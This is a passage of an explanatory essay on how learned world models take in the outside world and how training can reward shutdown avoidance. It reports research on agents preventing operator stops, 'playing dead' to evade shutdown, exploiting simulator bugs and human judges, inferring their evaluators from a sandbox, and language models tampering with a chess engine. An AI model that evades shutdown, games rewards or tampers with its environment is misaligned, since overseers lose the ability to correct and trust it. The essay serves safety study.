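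Users can also turn predictions into plans. A short program could ask the Predictor for the expected score of every antenna plan and then carry out the best one. With a 50% chance of a stop, the program would reserve the server, just like an ordinary planner that knows about the stop. Bengio and colleagues state that their guarantees don't prevent anyone from using the Predictor as part of an agent. They want any agency to be in separate code that people can inspect and whose actions the guardrail checks. *AI Safety* (2026) makes a similar proposal. An agent might suggest installing a software patch, and Scientist AI would estimate the consequences, but other parts of the system would provide independent verification and operational controls.

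## How a learned model takes in the outside world

STEM AI depends on the agent not knowing about people. This is hard to guarantee with a *learned world model*, which an agent acquires from data, because even carefully chosen data may contain traces of the computer, its operators or other parts of the outside world. Such information is a *leak* when it enters a model meant to cover only one domain.

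In *Epistemic exclusion* (2015), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky described the limitation that designers would need. An epistemic exclusion would stop an AI from modelling some part of reality, or restrict it to a crude model of that part. He thought it might be useful for a system that shouldn't model human minds in detail, because doing so could help it manipulate its programmers. He also saw an obvious obstacle, since most facts are linked to many others.

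Yudkowsky's example is an AI that predicts everything else in the world very well but doesn't know what is in your basement. Suppose an old freezer down there raises the electricity bill, and when it breaks, a repair van parks outside. An AI rewarded for predicting bills and vans will do better if it has some internal quantity that goes up when the freezer runs. Yudkowsky expected naive attempts to keep the basement out of the AI's model to produce something that functions as a model of the basement without technically being one.

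He also gives an example from arithmetic. Suppose we want a very good mathematician that never knows whether 333 is prime. It would have to avoid adding up the digits, because they sum to 9 and so 333 is divisible by 9. It would also have to avoid multiplying 3 by 100 + 10 + 1.

Yudkowsky concedes that most practical uses wouldn't need anything so strict. Designers could accept slightly worse predictions elsewhere, and a little knowledge of the excluded subject might be harmless. The antenna agent, for instance, can know about operators without having a reason to reserve a second server.

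### What a competent agent has to model

If good performance always required a model of the whole world, it would be impossible to keep even part of the world out of a capable agent's model. Researchers have long tried to prove that good performance requires some such model. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) traces these attempts to a 1970 theorem by Conant and Ashby, usually summarised as the claim that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues prove a stronger result. They object that the old theorem shows much less than the usual summary claims, because it would count a policy that takes the same action in every state as a "model".

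Their agent receives goals as instructions, such as "reach this state, then that one". They assume that for every goal with up to *n* stages, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. They can then reconstruct the environment's transition probabilities from the agent's choices alone.

The method offers the agent a series of either-or goals. Suppose a robot pushes a door that opens 70% of the time. It can satisfy its goal by turning left and then having the door open on at most six of ten pushes, or by turning right and then having it open on more than six. Turning right succeeds 65% of the time, so a competent robot turns right. If we raise the threshold from six to seven, turning left succeeds 62% of the time, so the robot turns left. We can infer from where it switches, without looking inside it, that its choices reflect a probability of roughly 70%.

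If *P* is the true probability of a transition and *P̂* is the reconstructed one, the error is limited by

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)))

For a perfect agent and goals of 101 stages, this puts the estimated probability of a transition that happens 50% of the time within about 7 percentage points of its true value. For a transition that happens 1% of the time, the error is at most 1.4 points, so the model could still give it a probability of zero. Richens and colleagues point out that agents needn't learn such rare transitions. An operator stopping one job in a hundred could be one of them.

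They also prove that an agent aiming only at the next state needs no model, since the same choices can be optimal whatever the transition probabilities are. They note that their main theorem shows only that the agent's policy contains the information, not that the agent uses it to plan.

The "environment" in the theorem is the set of states that the goals are about. If a chess player is competent at reaching many different board positions, those states are the positions, and the theorem gives us a model of the board. It would give us a model of the operator only if the player were also competent at goals such as "get the operator to leave the room". An ordinary chess engine has only the goal of winning, so it isn't general enough for the theorem to apply even to the board.

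The theorem's assumptions also exclude permanent shutdown. Richens and colleagues require that the agent can get from every state to every other state, but an agent can't leave a state of permanent shutdown. They also assume that the agent sees the whole state and that the transition probabilities never change. A simulator that operators sometimes interrupt may break both of these assumptions if the agent sees only the simulation.

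*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes the assumption that the agent sees everything, but its goals still concern the real states, including the hidden ones. As Cifuentes points out, an agent can therefore achieve a goal without realising it. If the goals concern only what the agent observes, an optimal agent may not need to know the real transition probabilities. In the extreme case where every state looks the same, those probabilities make no difference to its choices.

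The sales chatbot's reward depends on the words "payment confirmed", which the chatbot observes. So neither version of the theorem shows that the chatbot must model its customers' bank accounts, although it may still learn something about those accounts if that helps it predict the customers' replies.

A successful agent can be badly wrong even about much of the environment that the goals cover. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that no imperfect agent of a standard kind can keep its failure rate below a fixed limit for every goal when goals can be arbitrarily long. They therefore ask which individual transitions an agent must model correctly if it does well on goals that depend on them.

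In one experiment, researchers built a maze of 625 squares and gave an agent a model with gaps. They put a key and a door where their test had certified the model as accurate, and a pen and paper where it had not. The agent fetched the key and opened the door by nearly the shortest route. When asked to write on the paper, it behaved erratically and often got stuck in loops. Its ignorance about the pen and paper did not prevent it from unlocking the door.

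### Leaks in the training data

The theorems give the minimum that certain agents must model. A learned model can contain more, and researchers found clear examples between 2022 and 2024 in systems that are small by today's standards or out of date.

The example closest to the chess machine comes from Karvonen (2024), *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*. He trained networks with 25 and 50 million parameters only to predict the next character in transcripts of 16 million human games from the website Lichess. He gave them no rules, picture of a board or player ratings.

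Karvonen then trained *linear probes*, simple classifiers that predict a fact from a network's internal activity. For the larger network, the best probe identified the contents of 99.6% of squares. Another probe distinguished players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy. The same test on an untrained network gave 69.3%, so training accounted for about 21 percentage points of the accuracy.

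The network also used what it had learned about skill. Karvonen found the direction in its internal activity that separated strong players from weak ones, and pushed the activity toward the strong side. On boards scrambled by 20 random moves, this raised the network's win rate against the weakest setting of Stockfish, a chess engine, from 16.7% to 43.2%. The original win rate may have been low because the random moves resembled weak play, so the network predicted more weak moves.

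Skill is a property of the players, and the game transcripts never state it. But suppose strong players find the best move 60% of the time and weak players 30%. If the two groups are equally common, a network that ignores skill has to give the best move a 45% chance for everyone. A network that estimates skill from the early moves can get close to 60% or 30% later in the game. The same pressure to predict accurately produces a stand-in for the basement.

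Medical images can carry information that people can't see in them. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022), Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from several kinds of scan, a task that radiologists generally consider almost impossible. They scored the networks by AUC, the chance that a network ranks a random member of a group above a random non-member, so guessing scores 0.5. The networks scored 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms.

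The researchers looked for an obvious explanation and found none. Body-mass index alone scored 0.55, and the patients' diagnoses scored at most 0.61. In most cases, a ninth of the X-ray worked nearly as well as the whole image. Nobody has found a single revealing part of the data, so cutting it out is not an option here.

However, Gichoya and colleagues gave their networks the race labels during training, so their results show that the images contain the information, but not that a network trained only to find disease would extract it. The effect may also vary with the type of scan. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks trained on ultrasound videos of the heart predicted age and sex well, but predicted race less accurately and did worse at other hospitals. The networks seemed to rely on other characteristics that differed between the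 groups. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) found in *Bias in vital signs?* that models can learn patients' race or ethnicity from vital signs alone.

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can recover a fact that its training data never states. They gave Paris and four other well-known cities meaningless names such as "City 50337", then trained the language model GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 statements per city giving its distance and direction from other places. These places were all at least 2,000 kilometres away, so that no single statement would identify the city. After training, the model could often give the cities' real names, the countries they were in and what people ate there.

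The same method worked, less dramatically, for other hidden facts. Models trained on individual coin flips could identify whether a coin was biased, and models trained on input-output pairs could sometimes output the function that connected them. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 in the researchers' comparisons, but performance was unreliable, especially for smaller models and complicated structures.

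Treutlein and colleagues presented this as a first step towards finding out whether a model could infer dangerous facts that someone had removed from its training data. The distances don't include the word "Paris", but GPT-3.5 had already learned where Paris is and what people eat there, so it only had to match City 50337 to Paris. A system trained from scratch on physics could perhaps infer that something regularly interrupts its simulations, but it would have no facts about office workers to connect with the interruptions.

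### Filtering the training data

Filtering has nevertheless worked well in some large experiments. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after removing documents related to biological weapons. Their stronger filter removed any document with at least two terms from a keyword list, about 8% of the main training set.

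The models trained on filtered data did no better than chance on specialist questions when they had to assess each answer without seeing the alternatives. Their general abilities didn't noticeably suffer. They also resisted relearning the knowledge, even after 10,000 further training steps on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant text. But they could still use the information when someone included it in the question. Filtering the training data therefore doesn't protect a system whose users can give it documents about the excluded subject.

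Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical content from the training text of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and found that filtering was more effective on larger models. A model trained on unfiltered data could match their largest filtered model at predicting medical text with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. The largest filtered model scored around chance on two medical exams and did about as well as an unfiltered model on other subjects.

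Rathi and Radford removed individual tokens because removing whole documents is imprecise. For example, GPT-2, an early language model, learned some French from fragments scattered through English documents. When they removed whole medical documents instead, the factor of 7,000 fell to about 30.

How long the ignorance lasts is less certain. *DETER* (2026) reports that a model trained on filtered data needed only about 100,000 tokens of medical papers, roughly the length of a novel, to predict medical text as well as an unfiltered one. It needed about 2.1 million tokens if the developers had also trained it to be bad at medical text. *Deep Ignorance* gives a figure of 300 million tokens, partly because the two studies used different measures. A model can get better at predicting medical prose, including its style, long before it can answer specialist questions.

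*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) identifies a more basic limit of filtering. Even if a filter catches everything, making the trained model statistically independent of the removed data, the remaining data can still support the same task. For example, if someone deleted every sentence that identifies City 50337 as Paris, the distances would remain in the data.

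The leaks and the filtering results can both be explained by how much the excluded subject would help predict the remaining data. Player skill helps predict nearly every move in a chess game, so training constantly pushes the model to represent it. Facts about dangerous viruses help predict very few other web pages, so a model that has never seen them can predict those pages almost as well without them.

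For the antenna agent, the same question is how often the outside world affects the training records. If operators stop half the jobs, representing something that stops them will make a model much more accurate at predicting how jobs end. If the designers instead trained the model only on jobs that ran to the end, it would not represent stops. That omission would be wrong about the real system but consistent with all the training data, so training would not correct it. If the model kept learning while in use, its new data would soon include a stop that it could not account for.

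### From a leak to an incentive

A leak doesn't by itself give an agent a reason to do anything. Suppose the antenna agent learns its model from complete records, including jobs that operators stopped. It would acquire an incentive to prevent stops in four steps:

1. The records contain a correlation. For example, jobs submitted on Fridays often end early, because an operator clears the server before the weekend.
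2. The model represents the cause of the correlation. It needn't have a concept of an operator, because any internal quantity that tracks whether the server is about to be cleared will do.
3. The model includes a way for the agent to change that cause or block its effect. Here, it predicts that a job with a second server won't end early.
4. The change raises the predicted reward. As before, this requires the chance of a stop to be above 1/7.

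Gichoya and colleagues showed that medical images correlate with patients' race, but they trained their networks to detect it by supplying race labels. Karvonen found that a chess network represented a cause of its data, the players' skill, without being given skill labels, and used it to predict moves. Treutlein and colleagues also found a model that represented a cause of its data. GPT-3.5 identified an unnamed city as Paris from its distances to other cities and answered new questions about it.

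None of these systems could change the outside cause it had learned about. A network that predicts moves in other people's games can't make the players stronger, and a language model can't change a city's location. The systems also weren't choosing actions to increase a reward. These experiments are therefore good evidence that learned models take in information about the outside world, but they don't test whether an agent meant for one domain would exploit that information.

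The theorem of Richens and colleagues goes further in one respect. It concerns transition probabilities, which describe what happens after each action, so an agent it applies to must have information about what it can change. But the theorem covers only the states that the agent's goals are about. A designer who gives an antenna agent many goals about servers and jobs should expect it to learn how to keep a job running, though the theorem gives no reason to expect this if all the goals are about antenna shapes.

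The agent's model may also include a way to change the cause that doesn't work in reality. Suppose only senior engineers have ever reserved second servers, and operators never stop senior engineers' jobs. In the records, jobs with a second server always run to the end. A model that fits those records may predict that reserving a server prevents a stop, when the engineer's seniority actually prevents it. If the chance of a stop is 1/2, the agent expects 9 points from reserving and 6.5 from working straight through, so it reserves. But reserving doesn't affect whether the operator stops the agent's job, so it earns only 5.5 points on average.

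A system's behaviour is a poor guide to which step it has reached. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied Maia-2, a network that predicts the moves of chess players of a given rating. They looked at positions where it predicts a blunder for weak players and the best move for strong ones. Probes for 172 chess concepts, such as threats to particular pieces, were about 96% accurate whichever rating they gave the network. The network represented threats even when it predicted moves that ignored them.

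Retraining only Maia-2's final layer, which holds about 8% of the network's parameters, raised its rate of choosing the best move at the lowest ratings from 14.4% to 82.8%. Maia-2 receives the rating as an input, so this isn't a leak of outside information. But an antenna agent could similarly represent the operator's habits without acting on them, and a small amount of further training might make it act on them. Its designers couldn't rule this out by checking that it had never reserved a server.

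### How much change it takes

If an agent accepts shutdown now, we might hope it will still accept it after a small leak. Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, study when small changes to an MDP preserve this behaviour. They consider an agent that developers test in one environment and use in a slightly different one. The same mathematics applies if the two MDPs are an agent's model before and after a leak, provided the agent plans nearly optimally in both.

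They need a way to measure how different two MDPs are. They use a *bisimulation metric*, which treats two states as close if the same actions lead to similar rewards and similar futures:

*d*(*s*₁, *s*₂) = max over actions *a* of { *c*_R · |*R*(*s*₁, *a*) − *R*(*s*₂, *a*)| + *c*_T · *W*(*P*(*s*₁, *a*), *P*(*s*₂, *a*)) }

The first term compares immediate rewards. In the second, *W* is the smallest average distance that probability must move between states to turn one distribution of next states into the other. That distance is also *d*, so the definition covers all future steps. The weights *c*_R and *c*_T add up to 1. Two MDPs are close if every state in each has a close counterpart in the other.

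This kind of closeness doesn't guarantee similar behaviour. Suppose a leak raises the antenna agent's estimate of the chance of a stop from 14% to 15%. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the models before and after are less than 0.01 apart. But at 14%, working straight through is worth 9.02 and reserving is worth 9, while at 15%, working straight through is worth only 8.95. The agent switches to reserving. (The theorem discounts later rewards, which would move the threshold away from 1/7 without removing it.)

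Gunter and colleagues address this by requiring a margin. They call an MDP safe if every policy whose value is within ε of the optimum reaches a shutdown state within *N* steps on average. If we count a job as safely shut down only when it ends without a second server, then a model with a 14% chance of a stop fails the test for any ε above 0.02, because a policy that reserves a second server is almost as good as the best one. With ε = 0.5, the chance of a stop has to be below about 7% for the model to pass.

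They prove that if an MDP is safe in this sense, every sufficiently similar MDP is nearly as safe, as long as no other state in it is too similar to shutdown. All policies within ε/2 of the optimum then reach shutdown in an average of at most *N* + 1 steps. They can make the increase arbitrarily small by requiring the MDPs to be more similar.

The condition about states similar to shutdown exists because of a behaviour they call "playing dead". They take a safe MDP and add a state that resembles shutdown, except that the agent can choose an action with a tiny reward and a tiny chance of escape. Everything that used to lead to shutdown now leads to this state instead. Suppose the chance of escape is one in a thousand per step, the reward is 0.001 and the discount rate is 0.9. The added state is then within about 0.01 of real shutdown, and it gets closer as the reward and the chance of escape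 shrink.

An agent in the new MDP behaves as before until it reaches the imitation of shutdown. It then appears to be off for about a thousand steps on average before carrying on. It never reaches real shutdown, however small the change to the MDP was. Gunter and colleagues compare this to digital organisms that evolved to play dead in experiments. A learned model would take in the outside world in a corresponding way if it discovered that "off" sometimes means "suspended until someone restarts the job".

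The theorem is less useful for larger discoveries. If the chance of a stop is 1/2 and the antenna agent learns that reserving a server prevents it, the agent's predicted chance of a stop for a reserved job falls from 1/2 to 0. The guarantee is unlikely to cover such a large change. The theorem also requires the two MDPs to have the same actions, so it can't describe an agent that finds a command it didn't know it had.

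Gunter and colleagues warn that a "sufficiently similar" MDP may have to be so similar that the result is useless in practice. Their definition of safety is also easy to meet. If we count the end of the job as shutdown in every case, the antenna agent shuts down within ten steps even when it reserves a server to defeat the operator. Any MDP meets the definition if we add a one-in-a-million chance of shutdown to every step, because the average time to shutdown is then at most a million steps.

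A second result covers systems that don't plan but whose outputs change smoothly with their inputs, including language models. It limits how quickly the probability of eventual shutdown can fall as the environment changes. For a system with one shutdown state and a 90% chance of continuing at each step, that probability can fall by at most 110 times the size of the change. A change of 0.001, if small enough for the result to apply, could lower the probability of shutdown by up to 11 percentage points. Gunter and colleagues expect such guarantees to weaken as models become more capable, because a model that can tell testing from real use will represent the two more differently.

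## Whether training is scored in the simulator or in the world

Training can lead an agent to prevent stops even when its model doesn't include them and so gives it no reason to. The two antenna designs are each worth 10 points in the agent's model, but testing one of them leaves a process running that keeps the job alive when an operator tries to stop it. Suppose the developers start with many versions of the agent, half of which always pick that design while the rest pick the other, and then repeatedly copy each version in proportion to the points it earns in the world. If operators try to stop half of all jobs, versions that leave the process running average 10 points and the others average 6.5. After five rounds of copying, about 90% of the versions leave the process running, although none of them has a stop in its model.

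If the developers instead give each version the points a simulator predicts for a full job, both designs earn 10 and copying favours neither. Training changes a system, or chooses among versions of it, according to a score, so it favours anything that raises the score, including things the system doesn't represent.

### Scores from a learned copy of a game

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent entirely inside a neural network's imitation of a video game. In the real game, a scene from *Doom*, the player has to dodge fireballs that monsters throw across a room. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100.

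They recorded 10,000 games of random play. One network learned to compress each frame into 64 numbers, and another learned to predict the next frame's numbers and whether the player would die. Together these networks made up the copy. An evolution strategy then tuned a small controller with 1,088 parameters, which practised only in the copy.

In early experiments, the controller learned to move in ways that stopped the copy's monsters from shooting. If a fireball began to form anyway, the controller could make it vanish by moving a certain way, which is impossible in the real game. The controller's inputs included the copy's internal memory, which made the copy's mistakes easier to exploit. Ha and Schmidhuber compare this to letting a player see inside the game engine.

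The copy predicts probabilities, and a setting called *temperature* controls how randomly it picks an outcome. Ha and Schmidhuber trained controllers at five temperatures and tested each one in 100 real games.

| Temperature | Average score in the copy | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

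Random play averages 210 in the real game, so the two controllers with almost perfect scores in the copy had learned nothing useful. At a temperature of 0.10, the copy's monsters never shoot, whatever the controller does. A controller could survive there without dodging or finding a clever trick, so training didn't favour dodging.

More randomness makes the copy harder to play and its mistakes less dependable, so a controller gains less by relying on them. The best score in the real game came at a randomness setting of 1.15, although scores varied widely from game to game. At 1.30, the copy was so hard that the controller learned less from it.

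### Flaws in simulators that people wrote

Simulators with hand-written rules have exploitable mistakes too. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), researchers at OpenAI trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable boxes, ramps and walls. Hiders got a reward of 1 when all of them were out of sight and −1 when a seeker could see any of them, and seekers got the opposite. The agents learned by trial and error, with no reward for using objects.

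Hiders learned to build shelters out of boxes, seekers learned to climb in with ramps, and hiders learned to lock the ramps in place. After about 380 million games, seekers began climbing onto boxes and "surfing" them to the shelter. This worked because the simulator let agents push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground. Hiders also learned to push ramps into a corner at an angle that sent the ramps through the outer wall, out of the seekers' reach. In an early version with no outer wall, hiders picked up a piece of wall and kept running away behind it. OpenAI said that agents quite often find unintended ways to exploit an environment or its physics engine.

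*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour in AI systems. In one, researchers were training teams of agents to win small battles in the strategy game *StarCraft II*. The agents learned to run out of the area in which the training software controlled their units. The game's built-in AI, which wasn't meant to be part of the task, then took over and fought quite well. The reward kept rising, so the researchers assumed that the agents were learning to fight.

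The score for a simulated task can come from outside the simulator. In another account, people watched video clips of a simulated robot hand and judged which clip looked closer to grasping an object. The robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. It didn't need a model of the judges to learn this, because they preferred the clips that fooled them, and training reinforced the movements in those clips.

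Advantages that depend on a simulator's mistakes usually vanish outside it because the real world doesn't share those mistakes. Nobody can surf a box across a real floor by pushing on themselves, and an antenna that exploits an error in simulated metal won't work as well when it is built. The exception is a flaw that also exists where people use the agent. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent trained in the actual game of *Minecraft*, where players gather materials and make tools. The agent learned to make an item appear in its inventory by clicking on a recipe and closing the window too early. The reward function counted the item, though the agent couldn't use it. Because the bug was in the real game, the trick would still work there after training.

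### Newer learned simulators

Learned simulators are now good enough for some agents to learn long tasks in them and carry out those tasks outside them. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained an agent called Dreamer 4 on 2,541 hours of recorded human play in *Minecraft*. It learned from these recordings to predict the game and imitate the players, then improved by practising inside its own predictions, without playing the real game during training.

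Hafner and colleagues tested Dreamer 4 in 1,000 real games of an hour each. It made a stone pickaxe in more than 90% of them and an iron pickaxe in 29%, and found a diamond in 0.7%. An agent they trained by imitation alone, starting from a large vision-language model, made an iron pickaxe in 11%. Practice in the predicted game also raised Dreamer 4's success rates in the real game, the opposite of what happened to the *Doom* controllers at low temperatures.

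One reason is that the simulator is more accurate. When a person tried 16 tasks inside it, such as building a wall or riding a boat, 14 worked. Five worked in the best earlier simulator, which tended to fill the scene with structures that nobody had built. Hafner and colleagues also trained the agent on extra recordings of successful play. They left these recordings out of the simulator's training because including them would have made its predictions too optimistic.

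They also penalise the agent for straying from what it learned by imitation. The penalty is 0.3 times the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Suppose the agent has two actions and picks each half the time. If the imitation policy picks the first action 40% of the time, the divergence is only 0.02, but if it picks that action 1% of the time, the divergence is 1.6. This discourages strange actions that earn reward only because the simulator models them incorrectly. The penalty would be much smaller for an exploit made up of ordinary actions.

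The simulator can look back only 9.6 seconds, and inventory items sometimes change for no reason. Even so, *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 400 works, reports that agents trained on predicted experience can match or beat agents without a model in Atari games, continuous control and *Minecraft*.

Better simulators may also contain more of the outside world. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) points out that an agent usually gathers data from one local region, but other regions keep influencing it. An accurate simulator of that region has to account for those influences. If the antenna agent's developers built their simulator from server records that included stops, training in it could favour reserving a second server, and the habit would also work on the real system.

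### The circuit that picked up radio

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an experiment that tested circuits on physical hardware, without a simulator. Layzell built a board with ten transistors and a grid of computer-controlled switches that could connect them in different ways. A genetic algorithm tried wirings on the board, kept those that scored well and combined them to make new ones. The aim was a circuit that produced a steady signal of 25,000 cycles per second. Engineers normally use capacitors for the timing in such a circuit, but Layzell left them out.

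For signals above 60 cycles per second, the score was

*a* + *k* · (*f*_min / *f*_max) · (25,000 − |25,000 − *f*|)

Here *a* is the strength of the output, *f* is its average frequency and *k* is a constant. *f*_min and *f*_max are the lowest and highest of 20 frequency measurements taken over two thousandths of a second. A signal that averages 24,000 cycles per second and ranges from 23,000 to 25,000 gets 88% of the maximum for the frequency part. The term *a* rewards any output, even noise. Layzell added it because transistors connected at random almost never oscillate, so the search needed something easier to improve first.

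Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1% of the target frequency. But some circuits got high scores without oscillating steadily. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were amplifying radio signals from nearby computers, and that the signals were steady enough over the short measuring period to score well. The metal tracks on the circuit board acted as an aerial, and an open switch with very high resistance made the circuit sensitive enough to pick up the signals.

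The genetic algorithm had only switch settings and their scores, with no model of radio, computers or the laboratory. The score didn't depend on where a signal came from, so a circuit that picked up a signal from the room could score as well as one that generated its own.

Other circuits came to depend on equipment in the laboratory. Some worked only while the oscilloscope used to measure them was plugged in, because current was flowing through it. Some of the oscillators stopped when someone disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby bench.

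Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation could not in practice have produced the radio, because programmers have to specify in advance which outside influences can affect a circuit. If the programmers leave out radio waves, a circuit gains nothing from having an aerial. When Bird and Layzell simulated their successful oscillators, the simulated circuits failed to oscillate even though they included all the stray capacitance expected in the real board, which shows how easy it is to leave something out.

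### Learners that change their own data

The radio circuit used signals from nearby computers but did not affect those computers. A learner can also raise its score by changing the people or things that produce its data. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, call such a change *auto-induced distributional shift*. For example, a news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can do better by making its audience more predictable.

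They call an incentive for a behaviour *present* if the behaviour would improve the learner's performance. The incentive is *revealed* if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would learn that behaviour more often than by chance, and *hidden* otherwise. By these definitions, an ordinary chess engine has a present but hidden incentive to get more processing time.

Designers might try to hide an incentive by making a learner care only about its immediate reward. Krueger and colleagues devised a simple test of whether this works, in which a learner plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move:

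| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 1/2 more in the current round, but cooperating adds 1 to the next round's reward. A learner that ignores the future should therefore always defect. In this test, cooperating represents the unwanted behaviour of giving up something now to change later conditions.

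Simple learners trained only on immediate reward almost always defected, as intended. Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, a common method in which an outer loop trains many learners at once and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. With large populations, the learners often cooperated, although each still learned only from its immediate reward.

In any round after the first, a learner that always defects gets −1/2 and one that always cooperates gets 0, so the outer loop copies the cooperator. The cooperator would have got 1/2 by defecting in that round, but the outer loop only compares the two learners, which are in different situations because of what they did before. It can copy cooperators even if it compares learners after every round, because a learner that is cooperating now probably cooperated in the last round too.

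A second test gave similar results for a learner that only makes predictions. It guesses two random numbers that average zero, so its best guess is zero for both. But if it guesses more than 0.5 for one of them, the other will be exactly zero in the next round. The bad guess adds at least 0.25 to the learner's average squared error, but it also reduces the next round's error by the other number's variance. If the variance is 1, the reduction is up to four times the added error. Ordinary training didn't push the learner towards the bad guess, but population-based training often did.

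An outer loop isn't always necessary. Q-learning, which left the off switch alone in Langlois and Everitt's experiment, kept cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs of the prisoner's dilemma test. It usually repeats its last action, so most of its experience of each action comes just after it has taken that same action. In that experience, defecting doesn't look clearly better than cooperating.

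Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. Showing users an article increased their interest in its topic, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate, but its audience and their interests also changed faster, and their interests changed more in total. The audience typically ended up almost entirely one type of user. Greater accuracy might itself change users more, so the researchers compared recommenders with the same accuracy. Above 60% accuracy, those with this outer loop caused more change, but below that they caused less. The researchers modeled the users with a few equations and built in the possibility of changing them. The experiment therefore shows that an outer loop can increase such changes, but not how much it does in real services.

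The proposed remedy, *context swapping*, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every round, so that another learner gets the benefit of what it did. If the cooperator and the defector swap places, the defector follows a cooperative move and gets 1/2, while the cooperator follows a defection and gets −1. The outer loop therefore copies the defector, as the designers want.

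Swapping agents brought unwanted behaviour close to its normal level in both tests, although some small populations still cooperated up to 20% of the time. It didn't work well in the simulated recommender. Swapping agents only between jobs would not help with the antenna designs, because the lingering process raises the score of the same job that started it.

### Exploiting an effect or seeking power

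Dharna and colleagues conclude that "optimization pressure does not respect the nominal boundaries of a task", and the radio circuit is good evidence for this. Their further claim, that a system will reach outside its sandbox if it can achieve its goal that way, is too strong. Training can reinforce a behaviour only after some version of the system has tried it. Suppose a trick takes five exact steps, each with 20 options, and only the complete trick raises the score. A random attempt would succeed about once in 3.2 million tries. Hundreds of millions of games can be enough to find such a trick by chance, as may have happened with box surfing, but not to find a long and detailed plan. The radio circuits were easier to find because even weak noise earned some points.

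Few of these behaviours look like power-seeking. The *StarCraft* agents gave up control of their units because they scored better that way. The radio circuits used an outside resource but influenced nothing outside the board, and their dependence on nearby equipment left them less able to work elsewhere. The hiders did deprive their opponents of a resource when they pushed ramps out of the play area, but only in a simulated room.

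The learners that change their own data come closest to seeking power, because they gain by influencing what happens later. But even in the prisoner's dilemma test, cooperating doesn't increase POWER, Turner and colleagues' measure of how well an agent can do across many reward functions. The learner can reach the same two states next whether it has just cooperated or defected, so its POWER is the same either way. Cooperating puts it in a better position for one particular reward function but gives it no new options.

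Real-world training could still favour power for the same reason that it favoured an antenna. The lingering process in the antenna example helps a job survive an operator's attempt to stop it, and copying the highest-scoring versions spreads that process. A restricted model still limits the agent's plans, so if the operator shuts the process down, the agent won't look for another way to keep the job running. Further training on real scores might produce a replacement, but only if some version happens to try one.

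Scoring in a simulator where jobs are never stopped removes this pressure, but only if developers also use simulated scores to choose which version to keep. Suppose they instead train two versions in the simulator, one for each antenna design, then run one real job with each and keep the version with the higher score. Half the time, an operator stops the job run by the version without the lingering process, and the other version wins. Otherwise the versions tie and the developers toss a coin. They therefore keep the version with the lingering process three-quarters of the time.

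They could instead use real jobs only to find and correct mistakes in the simulator, which would guard against failures like the *Doom* controllers'. But one mistake they would find is that the simulator doesn't account for real jobs sometimes stopping early. If they corrected this, and the simulator also predicted which jobs survive, training in it would favour the lingering process too.

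## Language-model agents that know about their computer

The antenna agent would have to work out from its records that something stops its jobs. But a language model learns about operators, servers and off switches from ordinary text, before anyone gives it a job. Companies now run language models as agents that carry out multi-step tasks by issuing commands to a computer. If the task is chess, the agent may know about the computer running the game and be able to change it.

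Such an agent can also learn about its own surroundings while it works. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach. According to *Updates on AISI's work*, despite countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

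### Chess with access to the computer

In 2025 the AI safety group Palisade Research tested something close to Omohundro's imaginary chess machine. Palisade told several language models to win a game as Black against the chess engine Stockfish, and gave them command-line access to the computer for entering their moves (Morris 2025, *Sore loser*).

OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek R1 interfered with the game, instead of just playing it, without being prompted to. Press reports at the time put the rate of attempts at 37% for o1-preview and 11% for R1. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet interfered only after a hint. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) describes this hint as a statement that normal play would not succeed. The models that needed no hint were both *reasoning models*, which developers train to write out their reasoning at length before they act. All four models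 are now well behind the best available.

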